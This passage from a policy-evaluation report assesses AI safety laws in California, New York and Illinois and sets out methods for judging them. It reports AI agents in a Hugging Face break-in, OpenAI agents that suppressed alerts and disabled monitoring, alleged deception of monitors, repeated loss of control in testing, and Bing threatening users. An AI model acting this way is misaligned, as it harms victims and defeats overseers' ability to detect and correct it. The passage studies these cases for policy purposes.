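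Checking is the weakest of the three steps. SB 53 requires no audits. The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. California has since passed two laws on auditing, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). SB 813 creates a voluntary group of state-approved auditors, with criteria due by May 2027, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029.

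### The first year

The Legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry practice. A framework on a company's website in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the law had any effect. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes better evidence, a developer's framework designed expressly to match the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The company would have had no reason to write it that way without those laws, although the wording does not show that the company builds models any differently.

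Companies' incident reports and their summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public records law. Outsiders cannot tell how many incidents companies have reported until OES publishes its first summary of the incident reports.

The Hugging Face break-in lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. The statute's four kinds of critical safety incident show why. The table's last column applies them to a second case, in which agents in use inside OpenAI were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI,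 seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

| Critical safety incident | Hugging Face break-in | Agents that disabled monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury | No | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | No, because the known damage was far too small | No |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no reported injury | No reported injury |
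| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable, but the state said the threshold was not met | The closest match, if the agents used deception and the risk was high enough |

The fourth category is the only one that requires no actual harm, and it depends on the company first judging the risk. New York's employers similarly decide themselves whether the hiring law covers their software. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of developing models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", which sounds much like the fourth category. Whether OpenAI reported any such case to OES is confidential.

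The deadline also starts when a company discovers an incident. OpenAI says it learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A company that monitors its models badly therefore gets more time to report, or never has to report if it never discovers the incident.

A law meant to inform the state about dangerous AI incidents should almost always cover one like this. The break-in was therefore a hoop test, and SB 53 failed it. The definition was too narrow, and poor implementation does not seem to be the cause, since officials applied the definition as they read it. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, late amendments limited some categories to incidents that had caused actual harm. A short form for near misses would have spared OES a large number of trivial reports, just as the narrow definition does.

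**Enforcement.** Bonta's office opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and had served a subpoena by 2 October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta sued the company on 16 November. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, though an unfair competition claim can be based on violations of other statutes. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which would also violate SB 53 if those policies were part of its published framework.

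According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The reporting duty had not made this figure public, and the state had to open an investigation to learn it. Bonta says the company still refuses to give details of all the incidents it knows of. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has found the same problem, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. A court has yet to decide who is right.

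**Use.** Policymakers have already acted on the incidents. In September Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed in 2024, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported. The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under them the state would:

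- set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing at every stage, from training to use
- widen incident reporting
- have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- have the power to limit AI that designs its own successors

OES helped prepare the recommendations, so the confidential reports it received may have influenced them. But companies, victims and investigators had already made many of the incidents public. To credit SB 53 with a contribution, an evaluator would need to find something in the recommendations that officials could have learned only from reports filed under the law.

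Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, now also wants California to strengthen the law by requiring monitoring for serious incidents while companies train and test their models. That would close part of the gap. It would also burden competitors that have not yet paid for such monitoring, so OpenAI's request is only modest evidence that the idea is good.

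Ziosi and colleagues identify similar gaps. They say California needs to build more capacity to evaluate models, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also list choices the state still has to make, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. The writers are close to the subject, as one has since joined OES and another has joined Anthropic.

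### What a rising number of reports would mean

Suppose that OES reports 20 incidents in one year and 40 in the next. The number of reports is the product of three things:

reports = incidents × share that companies detect × share of those that they report

Very different situations can double it:

| | Incidents | Detected | Reported, of those detected | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 40% | 50% | 20 |
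| More harm | 200 | 40% | 50% | 40 |
| Better detection | 100 | 80% | 50% | 40 |
| More willingness to report | 100 | 40% | 100% | 40 |
| Fewer incidents, with better detection and reporting | 50 | 80% | 100% | 40 |

In the last row, the law has worked very well and the count has still doubled. A fall in the count would be just as ambiguous. The figure of 80 that OpenAI gave Bonta's office later appeared in a lawsuit against the company. Other companies may decide that being candid could get them sued and report less next year, even if their models misbehave more.

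Other measures can help to separate these explanations.

| Measure | More harm | Better detection | More willingness to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of very severe incidents | Rises | Hardly changes, because they are hard to miss | Hardly changes, because they are hard to hide |
| Time from the start of an incident to its discovery | No clear change | Falls | No change |
| Time from discovery to report | No clear change | No change | Falls |
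| Share first found by outsiders | No clear change | Falls | No clear change |

None of these is decisive alone. Very severe incidents are the best guide to harm, but they will probably be rare, so their number could change considerably by chance. If the true rate stayed at three a year, about one year in twelve would still have six or more. The amount of AI use also matters, since twice as many incidents among four times as many agents would mean that agents had become safer on average.

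Incidents that outsiders find can also be used to estimate how many the company misses. Suppose a company has detected 60 incidents. Outsiders, such as the owners of hacked websites, find 20 on their own, and the company also detected 12 of those, or 60 percent. If it detected the same share of all incidents, there were about 100 in total (60 ÷ 0.60), and it missed about 40. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations. It assumes that the company and outsiders find incidents independently, but conspicuous attacks are easier for both to notice, so the true total would probably be higher.

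OES may not have the data for any of this. The statute requires OES's reporting form to cover the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The form does not have to cover when the incident was discovered, how severe it was, or who noticed it first. OES could add those three questions, and should do so before the reports accumulate. It could also publish the answers in its annual summary without naming any company.

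The first summary may instead contain very few incidents or none, but we would learn little about safety from that. OpenAI alone admits to losing control more than 80 times, so a count of zero would mainly mean that the definition excludes such cases or that companies are not reporting them.

### A plan for judging the law

The plan below is the author's illustration. California has not adopted it.

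| Link | Indicator | Who holds the data | What success predicts | What failure predicts | When it can be read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies disclose | Share of new frontier models with a transparency report on release day; share of framework changes explained within 30 days | Anyone can check the documents, but companies hold the computing figures that show which models count | Nearly all, including models from companies that published little before | Missing reports, or frameworks too vague to break | Now |
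| Incidents reach the state | Of the serious incidents that officials learn of elsewhere, the share that the company also reported on time | OES, the attorney general, companies and victims | Most are already in OES's files | Officials keep learning from the news | First summary, 2027 |
| Someone checks | Share of reports that lead to a technical question, a test or a correction | OES and outside auditors | Some company claims turn out to be wrong | Officials file reports without follow-up | Late 2027 |
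| Policymakers use the evidence | Changes to rules that rely on facts first learned from the reports | OES, the Legislature and state agencies | New rules address patterns that the public did not know about | New rules would have been the same without the reports | 2027 and 2028 |
| Companies act | Costly repairs or delayed releases that followed a report or a framework rule | Companies and auditors | Dated records link the step to the rule | Companies soften their frameworks and change little else | From 2028 |
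| Harm falls | Very severe incidents for a given amount of AI use, with an estimate of those missed | OES, companies and victims | A fall over several years | No fall, although the earlier links held | After 2030, if ever |

The second link deserves the most attention in 2027, because the later ones depend on it. Setting a threshold now would make the result harder to explain away. For example, the state could say that companies should have reported at least 80 percent of the serious incidents it hears about from other sources. The total should include cases like the Hugging Face break-in, which the current definition leaves out, because otherwise a law that required almost no reports would get a perfect score.

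If the share is low, the remedy depends on the reason. Incidents that met the definition but went unreported would be an implementation failure, calling for investigations and fines. If most of the missing incidents fell outside the definition, more enforcement would not help, and the Legislature would have to widen the definition.

The third and fourth links need data that the law does not require anyone to publish. For the third, OES could state in its annual summary how many reports it followed up. For the fourth, the officials who draft new rules could note which facts came from the reports. Keeping these notes would take very little effort, and without them an evaluator in 2029 would have to rely on people's memories.

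### New York and Illinois

Two other states copied much of SB 53 before anyone could know how well it worked. New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, before SB 53 took effect. An amendment signed in March 2026 brought the act close to California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026, two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois was the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

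| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| "Large" developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Distinctive feature | Whistleblower protection, which New York's law lacks | An oversight office, and exemptions for universities | Yearly independent audits |

The revenue thresholds come from KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). The exemption for universities and the difference on whistleblowers also appear in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

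Copying has advantages. A company can write one framework for three states, as at least one has done, and officials can compare documents that follow similar rules. A second law is also a backup if a court strikes down the first. According to Moses, the US Justice Department has a task force that targets state AI laws, including California's. RAISE applies only to models that someone develops or operates at least partly in New York, and the Future of Privacy Forum thinks this gives it a better chance than SB 53 of surviving a claim that it interferes with trade between states.

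John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), which compares the three laws, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Bailey also argues that transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. The first argument is good, and it explains why companies write their own frameworks under SB 53. But the law's definition of an incident is itself a detailed rule, and it was out of date within seven months. The second argument depends on someone checking that developers keep their commitments, which only Illinois requires.

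States that copy another state's law risk copying its mistakes. To the extent that New York and Illinois adopted California's definition of an incident, they also adopted the gap that the break-in exposed. Three legislatures must then fix it instead of one, and each may wait for the others.

Identical laws also provide less evidence than different ones. This limits how well the three states can serve as what CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* calls laboratories, which try out different approaches. The same few companies are subject to all three laws, and a company that publishes a framework for California makes it available to everyone, so no group of frontier developers is left unaffected. Combining the three states' incident counts would not give a bigger sample either, because the same break-in could appear in all three.

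CSIS also finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that resemble existing industry practice became law. The leading companies therefore had to change little to comply, which makes a large early effect less likely. The passage of similar laws in three states shows that such laws are politically possible, but it is almost no evidence of whether they work.

Evaluators may still learn something from Illinois because it added an audit requirement. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests that the three states coordinated deliberately, each contributing a different part. If auditors in Illinois find that companies have broken frameworks they told California they were following, that would be strong evidence that transparency needs verification. If careful audits find few breaches, California would have less reason to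 pay for audits of its own.

Illinois also has time to learn from California. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law's duty to disclose information to the state begins on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later. If California publishes its first summary early in 2027, Illinois legislators will have most of that year to see whether the reports contain anything useful and to correct their own law before audits begin.

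## What the cases share, and when to continue, scale or stop

Illinois legislators may have to decide in 2027 whether to change their law, using only one summary from California as evidence. People also had to act on partial evidence in most of the nine cases in this table. For each case, the table gives the furthest observed link in the theory of change, the rival explanation that is hardest to rule out, and the decision people made.

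| Case | Furthest link observed | Main rival explanation | Decision taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health campaign in Ghana | The government revised its coverage figures | It was going to revise them anyway | Ghana removed fees for primary care in 2026, for reasons nobody has traced |
| Job training in California | The final result, employment over nine years | None that is serious, because the control group was random | None; researchers used the records to test a method |
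| Migration loans in Bangladesh | More food and spending in the first trial, but little new migration at scale | For the failure at scale: poor targeting, or less need in the new districts | Evidence Action closed the programme |
| New York's hiring law | Some employers published audits | The law may not cover the others | The city kept the law and promised better enforcement |
| AI companies' promises | OpenAI paused frontier training for 11 days | Pressure from officials, investors or the press | Six companies signed a new accord |
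| Outside testing | Companies documented responses to 25 of 179 serious findings | They had planned those fixes already | Illinois required yearly audits from 2028 |
| Chip export controls | Chinese models trail American ones by months | Leaks hide most of the effect | The US government restricted rented computing power |
| The EU's AI Act | The AI Office demanded information from companies | Any change may be due to pressure from elsewhere | Legislators postponed the high-risk duties |
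| California's SB 53 | At least one company wrote its framework to fit the state laws | Companies already published frameworks | Two states copied much of the law, and California's governor proposed stronger rules |

Only the job-training researchers could measure the final result against a random control group over many years. In Bangladesh, researchers used a control group to see within one season that the loans had led to little new migration. No AI case has a comparison that good, so each still has a plausible rival explanation.

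The companies that the policies are meant to influence hold most of the evidence in the AI cases. The chip controls are a partial exception, because outsiders can count servers in trade statistics and cooling units in satellite images. Elsewhere, evaluators depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, which may not reflect what the companies do. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. The institute therefore considers these companies' stated commitments an unreliable guide to their safety practice.

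Evaluators in New York and California, and those who studied outside testing, also had trouble telling what it meant when a company disclosed nothing, because a company that complies but has nothing to report looks the same as one that ignores the rule. Tax authorities address this problem by making some people file a return even if they owe nothing. AI regulators could likewise require every company that might be covered to sign a short statement that it had no incidents or that it considers its tool exempt. Some companies would lie, but regulators could act on a false signed statement much more easily than on a missing document.

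Several of the decisions came before the evidence that could have informed them. Evidence Action closed its loan programme before the second large trial reported. New York State enacted its frontier AI law before California's had taken effect. Illinois made audits compulsory four months before the Belfer Center published its study of whether companies act on outside findings. These decisions may still have been right, since waiting also has drawbacks. But an evaluator who wants to influence a decision should find out when it will be made and work out which links will be observable by then.

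### What early evidence is worth

Suppose a policy works only if five links hold, and each has a 0.8 chance of holding once the ones before it have held. The chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Confirming the first two raises this to about 0.51, the chance that the other three hold. More evidence about the first two cannot raise it further, because the 0.8 for each later link already assumes that the earlier ones held.

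Whether 0.51 is high enough depends on what is at stake. A simple rule is to continue if:

chance of success × benefit > remaining cost

Suppose the policy would cost 40 and be worth 100 if it worked, with both figures in the same units, such as millions of pounds. The next table shows the average result of spending the 40 after confirming different numbers of links.

| Links confirmed | Chance of success | Average gain or loss |
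|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | −7 |
| First | 0.41 | +1 |
| First two | 0.51 | +11 |
| First three | 0.64 | +24 |
| First four | 0.80 | +40 |

The untested policy loses 7 on average, so on these figures nobody should adopt it. Now suppose a pilot costing 3 can show whether the first two links hold, before anyone spends the 40. They hold with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If they do, the policy goes ahead and gains 11 on average. If they do not, the government drops the policy and has lost only the cost of the pilot. The plan as a whole is worth:

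0.64 × (0.51 × 100 − 40) − 3 ≈ 4

A pilot costing 3 turns a loss of 7 into a gain of about 4. It doesn't improve the policy itself, but it avoids spending the 40 in the 36 percent of cases in which an early link fails. The pilot would be worth running at any price up to about 7.

This calculation makes several assumptions:

- **The pilot is always right.** If it gives the correct answer only 90 percent of the time, the gain falls from 4 to 2. At 80 percent it disappears.
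- **Waiting does no harm.** If the delay would reduce the eventual benefit by more than about 13 of the 100, the pilot is no longer worth running.
- **Other policies do not change the benefit.** If another law would prevent half of the same harm anyway, this policy adds only 50, and it is not worth 40 even after a successful pilot. Policies can also help each other, as when a duty to repair makes testing more valuable.
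- **The policy either works fully or does nothing.** Partial success would raise its value, and side effects would lower it.

The probabilities are also guesses, and small changes in them can change the result. If each link has a 0.85 chance of holding instead of 0.8, the untested policy gains about 4 instead of losing 7. An evaluator should therefore try several probabilities and see whether the decision changes.

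In practice, the links in a chain are rarely all equally likely to hold. Suppose four links each have a 0.95 chance of holding and one has a 0.4 chance, so the overall chance is again 0.33. Confirming all four strong links raises it only to 0.40, where the policy just breaks even. Confirming the weak link alone raises it to 0.81, so a test of that link is worth more than 16 before subtracting the cost of the test. An evaluator who starts with the links that are easiest to measure can do a lot of work without learning anything that affects the decision.

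AI policies are often most likely to fail at the step where companies have to act on what a test, report or audit has found. Evaluators can sometimes examine that step before a new policy starts, because companies already have findings from earlier tests.

### Different evidence for different decisions

Dividing the remaining cost by the benefit gives the lowest chance of success that justifies continuing. This is 40 percent for the policy above, and 2 percent for an incident form that costs 2 and could lead to the same benefit. Evidence will rarely be good enough to show that a measure has less than a 2 percent chance of working, so a cheap measure that is easy to reverse should normally continue unless it does harm or has a broken link that nobody intends to repair. But the costs of cheap measures add up. Filling in 30 such forms costs a company 60, and the thirtieth probably adds little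 to what officials learned from the others.

Only the remaining cost counts when deciding whether to continue. If companies have already spent 25 of the 40 on preparation, they have 15 left to spend, which makes it worth finishing an untested policy that was not worth starting. Supporters of a doubtful policy therefore have a reason to spend the money before the first review.

Being able to stop a policy early makes it more valuable. Suppose a government pays the 40 in four yearly instalments of 10, and learns after the first year whether the first two links hold. It pays the other 30 only if they do. The policy then gains about 4 on average, almost the same as with a separate pilot, because the first year provides the same information. If the government had to commit the whole 40 at the start, the policy would lose 7 on average. Legislators can therefore justify a reversible measure with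 weaker evidence than they would need for a permanent one with the same costs and benefits.

Some measures are harder to reverse than they look. A government can repeal chip controls in a day, but it cannot undo any growth they caused in the Chinese chip industry. Companies that have paid for compliance departments may also come to support a rule that keeps out competitors without them.

Another reason **scaling** needs more evidence is that it adds a link. The large version has to work as the small one did, and in Bangladesh it did not. If this link also has a 0.8 chance of holding, the chance of success after confirming the first two links falls from 0.51 to 0.41, and the average gain falls from 11 to about 1. Before scaling, a funder should want to see the people who would run the full version carry out a trial without the designers' help.

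**Stopping** requires evidence about why the policy is failing. Suppose an early link has broken and a repair would cost 5. If the repair works, the first two links will hold and the policy will be worth 11 again. The repair is worth trying if its chance of working is at least 5/11, or about 45 percent. The chance may be well above that after an implementation failure, but it is probably far below it after a theory failure.

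The most useful evidence would come from a place that carried out the policy properly. A city could choose 50 employers at random, fully enforce its rule against them for a year, and compare them with 50 others. The comparison would show whether employers that must publish their audits then choose fairer tools, and so whether citywide enforcement is worth paying for.

Serious harm and a much better use for the same money both justify stopping sooner. The researchers who saw heart patients dying in their trial were right to stop it before they understood why. A policy that gains 4 for every 40 spent passes the rule above, but it should still lose its funding if another policy would gain 20 for the same amount.

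### Review dates and expiry clauses

Officials who have run a policy for two years have reasons to find it successful, so it helps to decide in advance what would count as failure. With a *review date*, someone must report by a set day, but the policy continues unless somebody acts on the report. Under an *expiry clause*, also called a sunset clause, the policy ends on a set day unless somebody renews it. A *stopping rule* specifies the result that will end the policy or force a redesign. The three work best together, because officials who have only a date can choose their standard after seeing the results, and they may never apply a stopping rule if no date is set for checking it.

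*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends a similar approach called *adaptive governance*, in which institutions act on the best evidence available, state what they do not know, monitor the outcomes and revise the controls as evidence accumulates. This is sensible, but revision is the step institutions are most likely to skip. It needs a named person who has a deadline, money to collect data and the power to change the controls.

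American agencies already have many of the powers they need to evaluate the AI they use. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, find these powers in laws on performance measurement, evidence-based policymaking and government purchasing. A 2025 federal memo on buying AI, for example, calls for plans that define measurable outcomes. Ho and colleagues think the hard parts are keeping evaluators independent and paying for them. They also describe a law school that nearly signed a licence under which it could not "test or review" an AI product, but got the clause removed at the last minute. A review date in a contract like that would have been useless, because the reviewer could not have collected evidence.

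Critics of fixed rules rightly object that a deadline can force a premature verdict. Suppose that 60 percent of sound policies produce the expected early change within two years, and 90 percent within four. A rule that ends every policy without that change would end 40 of every 100 sound policies if applied after two years, but only 10 if applied after four. The later date is safer for sound policies, but it lets bad ones run for two more years. A later deadline therefore suits policies that are cheap to run and slow to take effect, while expensive policies should face their first test sooner.

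A rule with three possible results also reduces this problem. A legislature could decide in advance to continue an audit requirement if companies have fixed at least 60 percent of the serious findings after three years, and to end it if they have fixed less than 20 percent despite full enforcement. A result in between would lead to a two-year extension, with a specific repair to make in that time. The law should allow only one extension, because otherwise a failing policy could be extended repeatedly.

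The other objection is that people will game the rule. Goodhart's law applies to thresholds too, and a company that knows the review date can behave well in the months before it. Expiry clauses also tempt companies to wait, since one that expects a law to lapse in two years may spend money on lobbying against renewal instead of complying.

Surprise and secrecy make evaluations harder to game. A reviewer can wait until the period has ended, then choose months at random and sample their records. Some tests can also stay hidden from the company. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". A company can still train its model for the kind of question it expects.

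The choice between a review and an expiry clause determines whether a law stays in force or lapses if nobody acts. Without an expiry clause, laws often outlast the reasons for passing them because public attention moves on. But an expiry clause also lets opponents end a useful law by blocking a vote. An expiry clause therefore makes more sense for a burdensome restriction, whose supporters should have to defend it again. A reporting rule that is easy to comply with is better off with a review date, because a one-year lapse would leave a gap in the records that makes every later comparison harder.

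### The burden of proof

Fixed thresholds do not settle whether supporters must show that a policy is needed or opponents must show that it is not. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks behind it "should meet a high evidentiary standard". Casper and colleagues wrote their paper partly in reply.

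The rule about costs and benefits supports Bommasani and colleagues on this point. A policy that costs 40 and that nobody can reverse needs a much better chance of success than a form that costs 2. Suppose a government requires a licence for every powerful model, and the danger later proves to be minor. Small developers may already have left the market, and the large ones that remain may want to keep the requirement. In the meantime, Bommasani and colleagues wanted research on *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do without it, and a blueprint that matches policy responses to different conditions. They also called for incident reporting and monitoring but, Casper and colleagues complain, did not say what regulators should do about either.

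Casper and colleagues mainly reply that a high standard of evidence is not neutral, because the existing evidence is biased towards certain kinds of harm. Companies disclose selectively. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others, and some have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger flew safely nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. AI companies fund or employ many of the researchers who would have to supply the evidence.

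Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from *process* rules, which limit how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They argue that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the process rule will produce evidence. They list 15 process measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments and whistleblower protection. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had nine of these fully in place and the United States had one. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) similarly concludes that weak evidence about the risk of people losing control of AI systems is a reason for outside assessments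 and incident reporting.

Opponents say that these measures would burden developers and lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that paperwork is much less of a burden than a ban, and that the leading companies have already promised to take many of the steps. They accept that process rules could lead to stricter ones, but only if policymakers conclude from the information that they are needed. Both answers are reasonable for large developers, but the first is weaker for a small company that has made no such promises and has no compliance staff.

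A more serious problem is that process rules may not produce the evidence. New York's hiring law and SB 53 are both process rules, and neither has given the public much evidence so far. Casper and colleagues point out that lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. They see this as a reason to make documentation compulsory, and they are probably right that voluntary disclosure would be worse. But companies can comply with a narrow reporting duty without writing down their most revealing problems. The argument for acting on thin evidence therefore supports adopting a process rule, but someone still needs to check whether the rule works.

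Casper and colleagues also point out that the 2024 article did not list the company ties of five of its 17 authors. They compare calls for more evidence with those that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries once made. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not refute the argument that costly and irreversible policies need better evidence, since people with no stake in the industry could make the same argument.

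Past cases give some idea of how often early action proves unnecessary. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report, examines 88 cases in which critics claimed that governments had regulated a health or environmental danger that was not real. It accepts the claim in only four cases: the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn disease. About a third of the 88 were real dangers, and scientists had not reached a conclusion about another third. In some of the rest, no government had regulated anything.

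The count of four false alarms is low partly because Hansen and Tickner required at least "high confidence" that an activity was harmless, which they put at 67 percent or more, so every unsettled case counted in the regulators' favour. Even without the unsettled cases, there were about seven real dangers for every false alarm. That ratio can't be applied to regulation in general, because the list contains only cases that somebody had complained about. False alarms can also cause deaths, as the swine flu response did.

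The study is less relevant to AI than it first appears, because it examined whether the danger was real but not whether the rule reduced it. A useless rule against a real danger would therefore not be among the four. People who worry about entrenching bad AI policy mostly mean rules like this.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger regulation, raises this worry in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). Because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, the group expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Governor Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough." The danger would be greatest if Congress copied such a law and also barred states from going further. Illinois could then lose its audits, and evaluators would have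 no stricter law left to compare with the weak one to see what it had missed. Ziosi and colleagues, who support SB 53, also expect California's initial decisions on implementing it to shape how the state manages these risks for years.

Supporters of modest laws reply that the realistic alternative is often no law at all. A weak law also gives an agency staff, records and a reason to ask for more. California's government proposed stronger rules within 14 months of passing SB 53, which offers some support for this view, although SB 53 may not have prompted the proposal. To look for entrenchment, an evaluator could record who cites an existing law as a reason not to adopt a stronger one, and whether that argument succeeds. Legislators can reduce the risk of entrenchment by writing the law as a minimum that later rules may exceed.

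Even if everyone accepted the distinction between process and substantive rules, they would still disagree about expensive policies against catastrophes that have never happened. Suppose such a policy costs 40 and preventing the catastrophe would be worth 10,000. The policy is worth adopting if its chance of preventing the catastrophe is above 0.4 percent. An expert who puts that chance at 1 percent expects an average net gain of 60, while one who puts it at 0.1 percent expects an average net loss of 30. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, reject such estimates altogether because there are no past data to calibrate them.

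Early evidence would do little to resolve the two experts' disagreement. If both agree that the policy's first two links have a 0.64 chance of holding, confirming those links raises the sceptic's estimate only from 0.1 to about 0.16 percent, which is still too low for the sceptic to support the policy. But if its designers could cut the cost from 40 to 8, both experts would support it even if they still disagreed about the chance of a catastrophe.
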